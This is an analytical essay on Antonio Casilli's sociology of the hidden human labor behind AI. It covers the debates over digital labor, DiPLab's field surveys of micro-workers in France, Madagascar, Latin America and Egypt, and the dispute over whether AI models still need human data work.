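# Antonio Casilli on the hidden human labor behind AI

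## From users' unpaid activity to the work behind AI, 2014 to 2019

Antonio Casilli (born 1972) is an Italian sociologist who studies the human work behind digital technology, and a professor at Télécom Paris, a French engineering school. He trained as an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, then moved in circles close to post-workerism, an Italian Marxist current which holds that capitalism turns all of life into work, not only time spent in the factory or office. In *Digital Labor* (2015), he recounts leaving Italy for good in 2001, when Silvio Berlusconi returned to power. In France he began studying social life on the internet, including trolls, Wikipedia vandals and the moral panic over pro-anorexia websites. He later founded DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a research group that studies the people who do data work, with Paola Tubaro. He also co-founded the International Network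 on Digital Labor, which connects researchers in the field.

Casilli argues that artificial intelligence depends on the badly paid or unpaid work of people who produce, label and check its data, and that automation degrades human work more than it replaces it. For example, to train a program to recognize cats, engineers show it thousands of photographs that people have labeled "cat" or "no cat". The program guesses the label for each photograph, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly after each wrong guess until its guesses mostly match the labels. Chatbots learn first by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, and then from people who write sample answers or rate the chatbot's answers.

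Casilli came to this subject partly through research on privacy. *Against the Hypothesis of the End of Privacy* (2014), which he wrote with Tubaro and Yasaman Sarabi, disputes the idea that social media users had stopped caring about privacy. The three authors describe privacy as a continuing negotiation in which users post something, watch how their contacts react, and then share more or less. Their contacts do the same, so no single person decides how private the network is.

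A year later Casilli was interpreting privacy disputes as disputes about work. In 2014, 25,000 people joined a class action that asked Facebook for €500 each. Casilli saw such suits as labor claims. He argued that the law has no category for someone who works by using Facebook, so people who object to what the company takes from them have to complain about their privacy. Similarly, he thought that if taking part in online life is work, then trolls who wreck a conversation can sometimes be committing sabotage.

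### Is unpaid use work?

Casilli set this out in *Qu'est-ce que le digital labor?* ("What is digital labor?", 2015), a debate with Dominique Cardon, another sociologist of the internet. He uses "digital labor" to mean any activity on a digital platform that yields value or data for the platform's owner, whether paid, barely paid or unpaid. A platform is a digital service that matches people with tasks, customers or content and collects data from what they do. Casilli's term does not cover software engineers or the factory workers who assemble phones, and he kept it in English because the French "travail numérique" suggests software engineers.

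In his half of the book, Casilli gives three reasons for treating ordinary use as work: it produces value, a contract governs it, and someone measures it. A holiday photo on Facebook, for example, helps the company sell advertising, the terms of service set out what the company may do with it, and Facebook counts the likes it receives. Casilli proposes changing the well-known saying about the web, "If it's free, you're the product", to "if it's free, you work there". None of his criteria requires effort, skill or even awareness. He accepts this and suggests that, at the limit, simply being online is the model case of digital labor.

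Cardon did not accept this. Lamoureux (2025), in *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots*, describes the exchange as a dispute over whether digital labor is coerced or disinterested. Cardon argued that people post, share and comment because they want to, and that calling this exploitation means overruling what they say about their own lives. He also thought the theory reflected a change of mood among intellectuals, which he summed up in a phrase that Beraud (2017) repeats in *Du travail à façon de la multitude au coopérativisme*: the internet was nice, and no longer is. In writing of the same year, he attributed the value to algorithms. He argued that a single like is worth next to nothing, but acquires a meaning for users and a price for platforms once algorithms have aggregated it with millions of others, compared them and ranked the results.

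Sébastien Broca, a sociologist at Paris 8 University, shares much of Casilli's hostility to the platforms but objects to the definition. He argues in *Les deux critiques du capitalisme numérique* (2015) that if any activity that contributes to a company's value counts as work, the word covers too much, even by Marxist standards. One could instead define work by the producer's lack of control over the conditions and product of the activity, and considerably fewer online activities would then qualify. Broca also cites Tiziana Terranova, the Italian theorist whose 2000 essay on "free labor" started much of this literature. She later wrote that calling users' participation labor had been a political choice more than a description of an indisputable fact. In *Le digital labour, extension infinie ou fin du travail ?* (2017), Broca treats digital labor studies as a symptom of a wider tendency to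 see more and more social activities as labor.

Casilli gives several replies in the 2015 chapter and the 2019 book. Drawing on the Israeli scholar Eran Fisher, he answers the point that users enjoy themselves by arguing that online exploitation is intense and alienation low, and that the two are linked because the same tools that keep people close to their friends collect the data. Many paid jobs are also pleasant, so enjoyment does not settle whether an activity is work. Nor do users always enjoy being online. In *Cannibal Machine*, his 2020 review of the book for La Vie des idées, Martin Gibert notes that it cites field studies in which young people from working-class backgrounds describe the "drudgery" of going on Facebook to keep an eye on what others post about them.

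Gibert finds Casilli's argument about click farms the most decisive. These farms pay people to press "like" on pages whose owners want to look popular, and fake clicks on Facebook reportedly brought in $200 million in 2013. Casilli argues that if a click counts as work when a farm pays for it, it should also count as work when a user does it for free.

The comparison with click farms can't decide by itself whether ordinary users are working. Nineteenth-century opera houses hired people to applaud, and nobody concludes that the rest of the audience was working. But most people would say that someone scrubbing their own kitchen floor is working, just as a hired cleaner is. The comparison does establish that a click has a market price, which Casilli put at just $0.008 in India in 2019. At that rate, the 4.3 billion likes that Facebook's users reportedly give each day would cost about $34 million,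 or less than two cents per user. The likes are worth a lot only in aggregate. Casilli can take that as proof that the company pools a huge quantity of unpaid work, while Cardon can take it as proof that the pooling creates the value.

Gibert raises a different difficulty, that users get something back. A free search engine or social network is worth a lot to its users, and he thinks sharing some information in return is still a good deal. Defenders of the concept reply that a factory does not count the use of its machines as wages. That is true, but factory workers don't usually use the machines for their own enjoyment in their free time, as people do with these services.

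### The argument of *En attendant les robots*

*En attendant les robots* (2019) moves the argument from social media to artificial intelligence. The title means "Waiting for Robots" and plays on Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, in which Godot never arrives. Casilli disputes what Pallez (2019), in *Le digital labor*, calls the myth of fully automated activities, and the fear that machines will soon leave people without work.

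Casilli starts from the way platforms cut jobs into tasks small and standard enough for almost anyone to perform, and record each task as data. In a passage quoted in LDH's *Métamorphoses du travail à l'ère du digital labor* (2022), he calls this process a metamorphosis of the productive human gesture into underpaid or unpaid micro-operations. He sees this fragmentation of work as older than platforms. Firms had been standardizing and outsourcing tasks since the late nineteenth century, and in 1956 the French sociologist Georges Friedmann was already writing about "work in crumbs" on the assembly line. The use of these small tasks as raw material for software is new.

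Casilli sorts digital labor into on-demand work, micro-work and the labor of social networking. His usual example of on-demand work is Uber. Drivers supply the car and the phone, an algorithm assigns them passengers, and they have no guaranteed income or steady flow of rides. The app also records where people go, when, and by what route, and Uber uses those records to match riders with drivers, improve navigation and develop self-driving vehicles. The driver therefore produces data for the company in addition to the ride, which is all the passenger is billed for.

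Micro-work means very small online tasks, such as tagging an image, paid by the piece. Casilli's main example is Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005 and closed in 2026. A company could post a batch of tasks there and have thousands of strangers do them at home for a few cents each. The tasks included sorting songs into a playlist, transcribing a scanned receipt, and saying whether a photo contained a face. Pay came to less than $5 an hour, according to a 2024 Publishers Weekly review of *Waiting for Robots*, the book's English edition.

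The labor of social networking is the unpaid activity that Casilli and Cardon had argued about. Users sort content and rate each other by posting, tagging and liking. Platforms sell what they learn from this to advertisers, and can now also use the same material to train AI models.

The clearest example of unpaid training outside social media is Google's reCAPTCHA, which asked website visitors to prove they were human by reading distorted words. Casilli pointed out in 2015 that these visitors were transcribing scanned pages for Google Books. Later versions had people read house numbers for Street View or pick out objects in photographs, which supplied labels for Google's image-recognition software. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid a few cents for the same task.

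The reCAPTCHA example supports Casilli's case much better than the holiday photo does. Nobody solves a reCAPTCHA for fun or to express themselves, so Cardon's appeal to what users want hardly applies. The visitor does not choose the task and has no say over the result, so it would probably meet even Broca's narrower test. Solving a reCAPTCHA is labor if any unpaid digital activity is. Idle scrolling is a far weaker case, but Casilli's definition does not distinguish it from solving a reCAPTCHA.

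Casilli does not want to separate paid from unpaid activities, because he thinks they lie on a continuum. Someone who moderates Facebook for a wage and a user who reports a violent video are both filtering content. A food critic and an anonymous restaurant reviewer both produce ratings. The same activity can be paid, barely paid or free, while the platform gets much the same thing out of it. This argument is persuasive from the platform's side but less so from the worker's, since a person who needs the $5 an hour is in a different position from one who is bored on a train. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Pencolé has suggested that "digital labor" began as an umbrella term for loosely connected phenomena. In his account, they were grouped together because people noticed them at the same time and were unsure how to analyze them, not necessarily because they shared a logic.

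### Artificial artificial intelligence

Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence". The service was named after the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. The slogan was quite accurate. A programmer could write a line of code that sent off a picture with the question "is there a dog in this?", and the answer came back as if from a program, although a person had looked at the picture. Customers wanted to be sure that the workers were not themselves bots, so the workers had to pass CAPTCHA-type tests every forty-five minutes, according to Gibert.

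The hidden workers behind AI can train a system or stand in for one. Those who draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs are training a system, because the boxes are examples from which software can learn to find pedestrians on its own. A worker stands in for a system when, for instance, they watch a shop's security cameras and flag thieves while the shopkeeper believes software is doing it. That product automates nothing, so the seller needs the watcher for as long as the customer keeps paying. Lamoureux reports that shoplifting detection is one of Casilli's own examples of such imitation. In later research, DiPLab adds a role between these two, that of people who check what the software produces.

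Evidence about trainers shows that AI has a labor cost which its sellers rarely mention, but showing that a product is a sham takes evidence about stand-ins. Casilli tends to treat the two as one, as when he describes automation as an engineer boasting about the machine in front of "a backroom where workers are killing themselves over micro-tasks". In 2015 he also said that even the most advanced AI could not recognize faces or compile playlists well. Software now does both routinely, as one would expect if a good part of the backroom work was training the software rather than secretly doing its job.

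Casilli argues that automation mostly shifts work to other people and makes it worse. His simplest example is the cash machine, which took over part of the bank teller's job and left another part to the customer, who keys in the transaction for free. Similarly, a company that "automates" its customer service may be passing fragments of it to pieceworkers abroad. The promise of automation is useful to employers even when the machines do not arrive. According to a 2019 summary by the Belgian association PAC, it serves to discipline workers and attract investors.

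Casilli notes that Japan, South Korea and other countries with heavily automated workplaces have low unemployment, which he treats as evidence against mass replacement of workers. This counts against the crudest predictions, but it is little help in judging whether jobs have become worse, since unemployment can be low when jobs are improving, when they are deteriorating or when the workforce is shrinking.

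In *Le hacker et le tâcheron* (2020), Broca raises a more general worry that Casilli and others risked replacing a positive myth with a negative one. In the 2000s, scholars had presented the hacker, free and self-directed, as the future of work. Casilli and others replaced that figure with the "tâcheron", the worker paid by the task. Yet most workers were still salaried, even in the technology sector, and the upheavals affected a minority whose size was hard to measure. Broca grants that journalists pushed the prediction further than the book did. They had some basis for this, since Casilli did write that the fragmentation of work signaled the disappearance of the free and autonomous hacker.

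### Housework, audiences and "inconspicuous production"

In a handbook chapter, *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Casilli returns to the question of what counts as work and traces its history. In the 1970s, feminists such as Mariarosa Dalla Costa and Silvia Federici argued that housework is labor that employers depend on but don't pay for, and that calling it love helps keep it unpaid. Casilli sees platforms doing the same when they speak of friends, guests and community. The artist Laurel Ptak had already made this link in 2014 with her manifesto *Wages for Facebook*.

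The other precursor is Dallas Smythe, a Canadian media theorist who argued in 1977 that commercial television sells its audience to advertisers, and that time spent watching is therefore a kind of working time. Casilli thinks platforms go further, because their users also write, film, tag and rate, and so make part of the product as well as being sold.

These precedents lead him to "inconspicuous production", a term the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman coined in 1970 as a counterpart to Thorstein Veblen's "conspicuous consumption". Casilli uses "invisible work" for whole occupations that society undervalues, and "inconspicuous production" for the unnoticed part of any occupation. A lawyer who argues in court also puts papers in folders, and an Uber Eats courier who delivers meals also repairs the bike and answers messages. Besides their paid tasks, workers on Mechanical Turk spent time training,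 researching and sorting out payment problems.

This gives Casilli an answer to forecasts of job loss, which list the tasks in each occupation and count those a computer could do. He says such lists include only the conspicuous part of the work. Lieberman had expected machines to take over the routine remainder, but Casilli expects the opposite, because that part requires unwritten know-how and common sense. In an example from 2020, he contrasts a question about logarithms, which a language model handles easily, with "how many feet can one fit in a shoe?", which was supposed to be harder. Current models answer both easily, but his objection to the lists does not depend on this example, because a forecast that leaves out half of what people do at work can be wrong however capable the software is.

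The new term both helps and weakens Casilli's position in the dispute with Cardon and Broca. He can now ask which parts of an activity a platform profits from, without having to decide whether using Facebook is a job. But he also finds inconspicuous digital labor in "all human activities", and Broca had already objected to the breadth of the concept.

### Later editions and Uber's labeling drivers

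By Casilli's count, the 2019 book had six editions in other languages before or alongside the English one. The Italian edition, published in his home country in 2020, has a blunter title, *Schiavi del clic* ("Slaves of the Click"). The English edition, *Waiting for Robots: The Hired Hands of Automation*, came out on January 8, 2025. In *My New Book 'Waiting for Robots' Is Out Now* (2025), Casilli lists updates on generative AI, the lasting effects of the pandemic, new policy and recent organizing by workers.

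Lamoureux went through the changes chapter by chapter. The reworked introduction compares AI to a used car, which needs constant upkeep. According to new figures, the share of American workers doing on-demand work doubled in 2021, from 8 to 16 percent. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is a new example of turning jobs into tasks. Staff fell from 7,500 to 1,000, and fact-checking passed from employees to users, who do it unpaid and in small pieces. The main addition is the argument that models such as ChatGPT still need people to train, check and sometimes imitate them.

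In October 2025 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, announced that drivers in a US pilot could earn money between rides by doing small digital tasks, such as uploading photos to train AI models. Uber had already tested the idea in India. Casilli responded within days in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* (2025). He wrote that platforms will extract any kind of labor that generates usable data. He argued that they present couriers, data labelers and content creators as unrelated groups, which confuses regulators and keeps the workers from joining forces. Uber had now put driving and data labeling in the same app. In his view, only the pay was new, since Uber had been collecting data from idle drivers for years without compensating them.

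Uber's announcement combines on-demand work with micro-work: a driver waiting for a fare in an American city can now label data until the next passenger calls. Casilli calls this the moment when all three forms of digital labor officially merge, which goes too far. The scheme doesn't include the third form, posting and liking on social media, which is the part of the continuum that Cardon and Broca disputed.

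## Field studies of the people who do the work, 2018 to 2026

When DiPLab began its fieldwork in 2018, nobody knew how many people in France did micro-work. Official labor surveys ask about a person's main job, so they miss someone who labels photographs in the evening for a few euros. Platforms publish large numbers, but these include everyone who has opened an account. Amazon claimed 500,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, but researchers' estimates ranged from 7,300 to 250,000, as Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli recount in *Counting 'micro-workers'* (2020).

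### Counting micro-workers in France

DiPLab started with Foule Factory, later renamed Wirk, a platform open only to residents of France. The team posted a questionnaire there as a paid task, got 908 usable replies, and interviewed about 90 workers, clients and managers. The trade union Force Ouvrière and a service of the French prime minister's office helped fund the project, and the platform helped pay for the survey.

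In *How many people microwork in France?*, Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli (2019) used this survey and public data to derive three figures: 14,903 "very active" workers, 52,337 "routine" ones and 266,126 "casual" ones. The figures differ so much because each comes from a different method.

The largest estimate is based on registered accounts. Seven platforms used in France claimed about 11 million registered users worldwide, and the researchers estimated the French share of each, mostly from web traffic. For example, 29 percent of visitors to Ferpection came from France, so they assigned 29 percent of its 50,000 users to France. Across the seven platforms, this method gave 319,096 French accounts. In the survey, 16.6 percent of workers used more than one platform, so the researchers cut the total by 16.6 percent, to about 266,000, to avoid counting people twice. That cut is slightly too small,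 because the workers used 1.27 platforms each on average, and dividing by 1.27 gives about 251,000 people.

The middle figure is an estimate of monthly visitors from France to the seven platforms. Most of the data came from SimilarWeb, a company that measures web traffic. The initial estimate was 62,754, and the same deduction reduces it to 52,337.

The smallest figure uses a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back, and sees how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. DiPLab had sent out its questionnaire in two waves, which brought 505 and 492 replies, and 89 people had answered both. If everyone was equally likely to answer, the number of workers on Foule Factory was:

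505 × 492 / 89 ≈ 2,792

That is 5.6 percent of the 50,000 workers the platform advertised. Le Ludec and his co-authors applied this percentage to all 319,096 French accounts and made the usual deduction, which left 14,903.

But people are not equally likely to answer. Someone who logs in every day is more likely to be caught twice, which makes the estimate too low. Correcting for this with data from Mechanical Turk raised the estimate for Foule Factory from 2,792 to 34,166. Using French workers' reports of their own activity instead raised it only to 6,531, which is close to the platform's 6,958 monthly visitors and so gives some support to the middle figure. The smallest figure, 15,000, has much less support because it applies an uncertain ratio from one platform to six others. In the 2020 version, Tubaro and colleagues say that they "speculate" about it, and that the three figures can't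 be added together or treated as nested groups. The announcement of DiPLab's full French report, *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI possible?* (2019), gives the 15,000 and "more than 250,000", the two figures that need the most explanation.

Le Ludec and colleagues compare these numbers with about 27,000 private-hire drivers and 9,300 Deliveroo couriers in France. Micro-work involves at least as many people but very little money, because the workers surveyed earned a little over €20 a month on average. If all 52,337 monthly visitors earned that much, their total would be about €1.1 million a month, roughly the combined take-home pay of 900 full-time workers on the French minimum wage.

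Global figures are even less precise, and nobody has a good count of the people who collect, label, correct and moderate data for AI. A 2024 report by Casilli, Tubaro and others for The Left, a group in the European Parliament, cites World Bank estimates that micro-work accounts for 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the world's labor force. But the World Bank's research groups these data workers with online freelancers such as programmers and designers.

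### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

The French fieldwork also produced DiPLab's best-known classification. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) combined the 908 workers' descriptions of their last task with an inventory of platforms and interviews with clients and platform owners. They classified workers as trainers, who train a system; verifiers, who check its output; and imitators, who stand in for it.

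A voice assistant can involve all three. Before it can work, people must record themselves saying things like "turn on the kitchen lights", and others transcribe the recordings and label the speaker's tone or age. Once it is on sale, verifiers listen to users' requests and check whether the assistant transcribed them correctly. For imitators, *Fabricar os dados* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024) gives the example of Google Duplex, which phones businesses to make bookings. In 2019 it emerged that call center workers were making about a quarter of the calls.

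The car industry can create a lot of work just for trainers, because self-driving software learns from labeled street images. In *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry*, Tubaro and Casilli (2019) write that the industry is one of the largest clients of micro-work, which is done at the end of long supply chains.

These chains can be very complicated. One French worker checked a voice assistant for an American technology company through a Chinese platform. The platform had advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor recruited workers, and an Italian one handled daily management. In a network analysis of online labor platforms, Tubaro had found that workers in such chains face tighter constraints than those on open marketplaces but get higher rewards.

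Tubaro and colleagues call micro-work a "structural" part of AI production that will not vanish as the technology matures. Their fieldwork shows that all three kinds of work existed in 2017 and 2018, but it can't show that they will last. To support that prediction, Tubaro and colleagues argue that machine learning will keep needing more data. This argument is weakest for imitators, because a company has every reason to stop using them once its software works.

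### From France to Madagascar

During the French study, the team noticed that many French technology companies were also sending work to poorer French-speaking countries. Call centers and data-entry offices in Madagascar, a former French colony, had served foreign clients since the 1990s. Few people there can afford good internet at home, so most data workers are employees of small local firms that provide the computers. Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Casilli published the main study of this trade in 2023.

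The fieldwork, done in 2021 and 2022, comprised 294 questionnaires, 215 interviews (180 of them with workers) and observation at four companies in the capital (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, *Where does AI come from?*, 2025). Nine in ten workers were under 35, and three quarters had a higher-education degree. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports that most had higher pay and better social protection than they would have had in the informal economy. However, around half of their pay was a performance bonus, so their income varied from month to month. Workers said their pay was low for the cost of living in the capital, and promotion was rare because the French clients kept most of the control.

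The study's clearest case of imitation is the shoplifting detection system that Casilli often cites. A French start-up sold the system to shops, and it sent alerts to a cashier's or manager's phone. Workers from three subcontractors in Madagascar and one in Indonesia watched video clips and had less than a minute to label any suspicious behavior. As Viana Braz and colleagues retell it, the researchers discovered that some of the clips were coming live from customers' shops, so the workers were acting as remote security guards.

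The same workers also prepared data and checked results for the start-up's software. A label on a live clip could be used both to catch a thief and to train the system, so it is hard to say whether the product was a sham or unfinished, and it may have been both. Either way, the shops were paying for automatic detection, and people in Antananarivo were doing at least part of the work. One proven case is little evidence of how common this is. In Egypt, the owner of a data company told the researchers that workers near Cairo were checking footage from Chinese face-recognition cameras, but the team couldn't establish whether they were standing in for the software.

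Findings from Madagascar also complicate the common proposal to reclassify platform workers as employees. Malagasy data workers already have employment contracts, which bring steadier pay, colleagues and some training. But the contracts are often short, and the local firms often have little money. Tubaro and colleagues argue that, whatever their legal status, workers are disadvantaged mainly by being outside the rich companies that use the data.

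### Latin America and Egypt

In Latin America, people mostly do this work from home, on international platforms. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares 220 workers in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela, surveyed in 2021 and 2022, with 477 surveyed in Brazil in 2023. The researchers used nearly the same questionnaire of over 100 questions in all three countries, posting it as a paid task, mainly on the platform Microworkers. They also conducted interviews.

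Argentine workers mostly wanted dollars. Inflation was eroding their wages, and in 2022 a dollar was worth on average about twice as much on the parallel market as at the official rate. Two thirds of those surveyed treated data work as a supplement, and 55 percent mainly saved the money. In Brazil, by contrast, almost two thirds of the workers were women, many of them mothers without a decently paid main job. They could fit tasks in at home between other duties, and they earned slightly more than the men, partly because they logged in more often. Brazilian workers made about $1.80 an hour.

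In Venezuela, three quarters of the workers depended on platforms as their main source of income, and almost two thirds had university degrees, often in engineering or computing. They used their education mainly to get around power cuts, slow connections and platform rules, because the tasks needed little training. Solving CAPTCHAs paid $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand, and a set of selfies for face-recognition software paid $3 to $5. One platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in international projects, partly because of complaints about quality. The researchers blame old computers and bad connections for much of the quality problem.

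The pandemic affected these results. When the team returned to the workers in 2022, many had left the platforms, though fewer had done so in Argentina and Venezuela, where the economic crisis continued. In a separate paper on COVID-19, Tubaro and Casilli disputed the idea that platforms had softened the effect of layoffs on workers. They argued that platforms transfer economic risk from clients to workers, and that couriers and drivers also bore the health risk.

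DiPLab released its most recent country study, *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), in January 2026. The researchers collected 639 complete questionnaires through Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024, and later held focus groups. Three quarters of the workers were men, and average earnings were $58.76 a month. The report compares this with a national minimum wage of about $147.

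That comparison is misleading, because the minimum wage is for a full-time job and these people spent 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. They earned $1.22 an hour, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01. At their rate, working 40 hours a week would bring in about $210 a month, more than the average Egyptian salary. But workers can't count on 40 hours of tasks. Many in the survey had earnings that varied widely over three months, and nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month.

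The report also says that hourly rates have been frozen since 2018, but it compares the $1.22 with a figure of $4.43 from an International Labour Organization (ILO) survey, which would mean a large drop. The survey's average for Africa was $1.33, which is a much better baseline and suggests little change.

| Country and fieldwork | Questionnaires | Age | University degree | Average monthly pay | Dependence on the income | Source |
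|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | 908 | Almost two thirds aged 25–44 | About 40% | Just over €20 | A supplement for over two thirds | Le Ludec and colleagues; Casilli and colleagues |
| Madagascar, 2021–22 | 294 | 90% under 35 | About 75% (higher education) | No average given; about half is bonus | Main income, from a full-time job | Tubaro and colleagues; Casilli and colleagues |
| Argentina, 2021–22 | 220 | 71% aged 18–34 | 41% | $83 | Main income for 31% | Tubaro and colleagues |
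| Brazil, 2023 | 477 | 71% aged 18–34 | 43% | $112 | Main income for 34% | Tubaro and colleagues |
| Venezuela, 2021–22 | 214 | 68% aged 18–34 | 63% | $70 | Main income for 75% | Tubaro and colleagues |
| Egypt, 2024 | 639 | 74% aged 18–34 | At least 70% | $59 | 75% need it to pay their bills | Raymond and colleagues |

The 75 percent figure for Egypt counts workers who need platform money to pay the bills, while the same figure for Venezuela counts those for whom it is the main income, a stricter measure. In Brazil, where the team asked about both, 66 percent needed the money to pay the bills and 34 percent had it as their main income. Egyptian workers' reliance on platform income is probably closer to that of Brazilians than Venezuelans.

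Casilli has put the pay for such work at about $6 to $120 a month. The averages from France, Latin America and Egypt all fall within that range, though none is near the bottom. They cover a month of mostly part-time data work, sometimes on several platforms, so they are not equivalent to full-time wages. Individual earnings also varied enormously, with about a third of the Argentine workers earning close to nothing and a few earning a lot.

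All the platform surveys are weakened by self-selection. Someone who had given up on Microworkers the month before never saw the questionnaire, and someone with better-paid tasks available had little reason to spend half an hour on it. The researchers could hardly have avoided this, because nobody has a full list of data workers from which to draw a random sample. The surveys are good evidence that highly educated people do this work for very little money, and the interviews explain why, but the survey figures are unreliable as national averages. Even the difference in the share of women, 64 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Argentina, could partly reflect who happens to use Microworkers in each country.

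### Old lines of dependence

In the ILO survey, workers in North America averaged $4.70 an hour, three and a half times what workers in Africa averaged on the same international platforms. Casilli connects such gaps with the history of empire, and was already writing about "digital coloniality" in 2017. In *Global Inequalities*, he and his colleagues map the main flows of data work. One runs from India and the Philippines to Britain, the rest of Europe and above all the United States; another runs from French-speaking Africa to France; and a third runs from Latin America to the United States. They point out that Britain once ruled India, the United States ruled the Philippines, and France ruled much of West Africa and Madagascar.

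Madagascar is the best case for this view. The clients are mainly French and keep control of the process, and the workers often speak French. Latin America fits less well, because Spain and Portugal colonized it but most of its data work goes to the United States. Casilli and his co-authors call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century American policy of keeping European powers out of the region. They also say the trade does not simply copy old empires. But if a flow to the former colonizer counts as a colonial legacy, and a flow to a different power counts as another old dependence, it is hard to think of a flow that would count against the theory. Venezuelans who solve CAPTCHAs for platforms based in Russia come close to doing so, as do Egyptian firms that work for China and the Gulf.

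DiPLab expected supply chains to follow languages, and it went to Madagascar after finding that French companies were sending work to French-speaking countries. A study that chooses countries this way will find colonial links if there are any, but it can't measure how much of the trade follows them, and the map doesn't show volumes. Even the shoplifting start-up had a subcontractor in Indonesia, which was a Dutch colony rather than a French one.

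Casilli and his co-authors write that AI producers "tap into pools of disadvantage". Their field studies support this simpler explanation much better than the colonial one. AI companies look for people who are educated enough to do the tasks, speak the right language where that matters, and have few better options. Colonial rule helped create those conditions in Madagascar, as did economic collapse in Venezuela and a shortage of decent jobs in Brazil, especially for mothers. France has such people too. Most of the workers on Foule Factory were women, often with children, and more than one in five lived below the poverty line.

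## Does AI still need this labor? The dispute from 2019 to 2026

Casilli often conflates three claims: today's AI depends on human data work, it always will, and AI does not replace workers. Each needs its own evidence, because the first doesn't imply the other two. AI could depend on this work now and stop needing it later, and a company can pay labelers in Nairobi and still lay off translators in Paris.

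### What ChatGPT added

In *Je weiter der Ausbau der künstlichen Intelligenz voranschreitet* (2024), an interview with Nikolas Kill for the German journal Soziopolis, Casilli says that when a supposedly brilliant new AI comes out, he sits on the riverbank and waits for the body of his enemy to float past. He didn't have to wait long with ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and by January 2023 the public knew that workers in Kenya were helping to train and moderate it. The outsourcing company Sama had recruited them. Casilli adds that internal OpenAI documents later pointed to workers in South Africa, the Philippines, India, Turkey and the United States.

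A model that has only learned to predict the next word may continue a question with another question. To turn it into a chatbot, workers first write example answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and workers rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then generates many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Other workers label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter that blocks such text.

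Casilli's first claim was therefore right about ChatGPT, although he got one detail wrong when he told Kill that the "pre-trained" in GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) refers to this kind of micro-work. Pre-training is the stage that needs no annotators, because the model learns to predict the next word and the text already contains it. It does need an enormous amount of human writing, much of which Casilli also counts as digital labor. Lamoureux gives posts on X and WordPress as examples.

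The reward model also lets developers train a system with relatively little human judgment. OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. A system can depend completely on such work even if few people do it.

### A passing stage?

Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, both at Microsoft Research, published *Ghost Work* in 2019, the same year as *En attendant les robots*. They write that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans" and call this "the paradox of automation's last mile". In their account, each kind of task is temporary. People label pictures until software can do it, and then companies need people for the next task software can't do.

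Casilli puts more emphasis on AI's lasting need for this labor. "Data work will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI," he told Arets in a 2025 interview, *The myth of automation*. He said that developers constantly have to train their systems, adapt them to new customer requirements and check them for errors. He had gone further in the 2024 Soziopolis interview, titled in English *The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor*. He reasoned there that AI systems cannot train and check themselves.

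Both sides expect new tasks to keep appearing, so they disagree less than it seems. But in Gray and Suri's version, whole categories of work can vanish, and the total amount of work doesn't have to grow. Casilli's version requires the total to grow and relies on a premise about what AI can't do.

That premise was already partly false in 2024. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers against a written list of principles and picks the better one. These choices replaced human rankings for harmlessness, though people still ranked answers for helpfulness. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli of the University of Zurich had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers label the same tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth as much. The researchers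 still relied on trained human annotators for the labels they used to measure the accuracy of both.

Code and mathematics need even less human rating. Software can run a program against tests, compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or check a formal proof line by line. The model attempts a problem many times, the software checks each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that passed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model this way in 2025, with no human-written sample solutions at that stage. The model's accuracy on problems from an American high school math competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

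Casilli argued that DeepSeek had changed nothing fundamental. In Creatives Unite's *Don't believe the hype of DeepSeek & Open AI*, he describes AI as a "front office" of a few highly paid engineers and a "back office" of millions of badly paid workers, in China as elsewhere. That back office exists, but R1-Zero learned to solve the problems it practiced on without workers rating its answers, although people had written those problems and the text it started from.

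In his review of the English edition, Lamoureux raises a related objection, asking whether micro-work will grow when ChatGPT seems to work without special training. Casilli answers in the book that such models still need people, for instance to help them process foreign languages and regional accents. He also argues that the most reliable data still come from users and micro-workers, despite all the synthetic data that models now produce.

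The first part of this answer shows that AI still needs some people, but not that it needs more of them. Whether the second part is true depends on the subject. Solutions checked by software are probably more reliable than labels from hurried pieceworkers, but native speakers are hard to replace for a language with little written material online.

The title of Casilli's book is out of date in comparing automation to Godot, who never arrives. Current models transcribe speech, describe photographs, translate, answer customers and write working software, sometimes for hours without help. They can do much of the work that was sold on Mechanical Turk in 2005.

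### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, announced on August 25 that it would close the service, and shut it down on September 30. In the notice, which Kauffman (2026) reproduces in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Amazon says only that it made the decision "following an assessment".

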